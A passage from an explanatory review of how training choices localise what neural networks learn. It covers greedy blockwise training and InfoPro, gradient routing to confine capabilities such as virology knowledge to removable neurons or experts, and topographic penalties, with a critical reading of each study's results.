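To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each layer kept. They trained one network to reconstruct the image from each layer's activations and another to predict the label from them. In the end-to-end network, information about the image decreased gradually from layer to layer, while information about the label stayed about the same. With blocked gradients, both dropped sharply in the first few blocks.

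The early blocks had discarded information that would have helped later ones. Suppose the label depends on whether two features match, and a third feature agrees with the label 70% of the time. The first block can pass on only two features and is too simple to compare the pair. Its own classifier gains nothing from the pair, so the block learns to pass on the third feature and drops at least one of the other two. Later blocks then can't exceed 70% accuracy, even if they could have compared the pair. In end-to-end training, the gradient from the later layers trains the first block to keep both features of the pair.

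Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on images where they knew which information mattered. They pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained networks to identify the digit, its position or the background. Networks trained end to end kept the information needed for their task through every layer, while networks with four separately trained blocks usually lost some of it.

As with forward-forward training, some of the effect could come from having an objective at every block. But deeply supervised networks, an older design, also have classifiers at hidden layers, and they let gradients through. Wang and colleagues note that the poor results of greedy training seem at odds with the work on those networks. Greedy InfoMax blocks gradients and still does well, so blocking them doesn't always cause the problem. The damage seems to occur when a block gets no signal from later layers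 and its own objective rewards only what is immediately useful.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, InfoPro, also trains each block to reconstruct the original image. This rewards the block for keeping information that its own classifier can't use. They also gave each block a larger classifier, and the table shows the effect of each change on the error rate.

| Blocks | Simple classifier | Larger classifier | Larger classifier and reconstruction |
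|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 21.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 16.2% | 14.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the larger classifier. This fits the explanation, because a better classifier can use more of what the block passes on. Reconstruction helps further at every size. Replacing the classification loss with a contrastive one, which pulls together the representations of images with the same label, reduced the error with sixteen blocks to 12.8%. On ImageNet, a 101-layer network split into only two blocks did about as well as one trained end to end.

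Blocking gradients clearly changes the representation here, but the change doesn't help much with interpreting the network. The greedy blocks make the label easy to decode early on, but they retain less other information. InfoPro restores the missing information by training each block to keep as much of the image as it can, but this broad objective is an even poorer guide to which features the block has learned.

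### Choosing where a network learns something

Researchers can also control where a network learns a capability while still training it end to end. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by blocking gradients in places that depend on the training example, without changing the forward pass. A unit's error term is a sum over the units it feeds, and gradient routing multiplies each part of that sum by a number α the researcher chooses for each kind of example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one to 0 stops the gradient along that connection.

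Cloud and colleagues used this to train a network that compresses MNIST digits into 32 numbers. For images of 0 to 4, they let gradients through only the first 16 numbers, and for images of 5 to 9, only through the last 16. They also penalised the total size of the numbers to encourage the two halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone, which could reproduce 5 to 9 but gave almost the same output for every image of 0 to 4. This separation is harder than it might seem, because a network that has seen only half of the digits can still compress and reproduce the others well.

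Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million weights, routing the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension that runs through its middle layers. The words that aligned best with this dimension after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they hadn't routed the gradients for those words. They call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned a useful feature, it also helps with related examples, so training does less to build the same feature elsewhere in the network.

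But the region may also learn things unrelated to its intended topic. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the model was clearly using the neurons for much more than virology. After a little retraining on ordinary text and two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The virology knowledge was therefore partly localised, but the region was far from self-contained.

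*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with this by switching off the chosen weights whenever the network trains on ordinary data, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. It also blocks updates to particular weights rather than the gradients flowing through activities, because blocking those gradients disrupts learning elsewhere and lets more unwanted knowledge into other weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar scheme to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks and use only some of them for each word. Hazardous text updates only a few removable experts, and general text updates only the others.

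These methods show that researchers can place a capability in a known part of a network without a local learning rule. But they have to choose the capability in advance and find at least some examples of it. Cloud and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to which data they route, where they send it and how strongly they mask the gradients. Even when routing works, it doesn't explain how the chosen neurons produce the capability.

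### Arranging neurons on a grid

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested a different kind of locality, based on where neurons are and not on how they learn. They assigned the units in each layer of an image transformer to positions on a grid and trained the network by backpropagation with the extra loss

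α Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

summed over neighbouring pairs of units, where w_i is the list of weights belonging to unit i. This penalty encourages neighbours to have similar weights, loosely like the maps in visual cortex, where nearby neurons tend to respond to similar things.

For each of 20 image classes, they found the 16 units most active for that class. They then used activation patching to copy these units' activities from an image of the class to a different image, and measured how much the output for the class changed. Without the penalty, this change was 1.68 times the change from copying 16 random units. The ratio was 2.27 with a weak penalty and 2.79 with a strong one. However, individual units were no more selective. On a scale from 0 (responds equally to every class) to 1 (responds to only one class), the average unit scored 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strong one.

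Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty gathers a class's influence into spatial clusters without giving individual neurons clearer meanings. The evidence for clusters is weak. The 16 units were on average 9.9 grid steps apart with the strong penalty and 10.6 without it, and random units would also be expected to average 10.6. The increase in influence is uncertain too. It is highly significant if all 60 combinations of class and random seed are treated as independent, but there were only three networks of each kind, and comparing those gives p = 0.08. In a smaller transformer, the strong penalty didn't increase the ratio.

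They also report that a sparse autoencoder needed 11% fewer active features to describe the network with the strong penalty, which could mean less superposition. But that network was less accurate (59.6% compared with 61.2%), and accuracy explains much of the variation in this measure. The counts are also puzzling because they exceed 1,100 active features at a time, while the autoencoder described in the paper allows only 32.

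The lower accuracy and unchanged selectivity fit a wider pattern. Sharkey and colleagues say that many attempts to train networks to have interpretable activities have hurt performance and still not fully prevented superposition.
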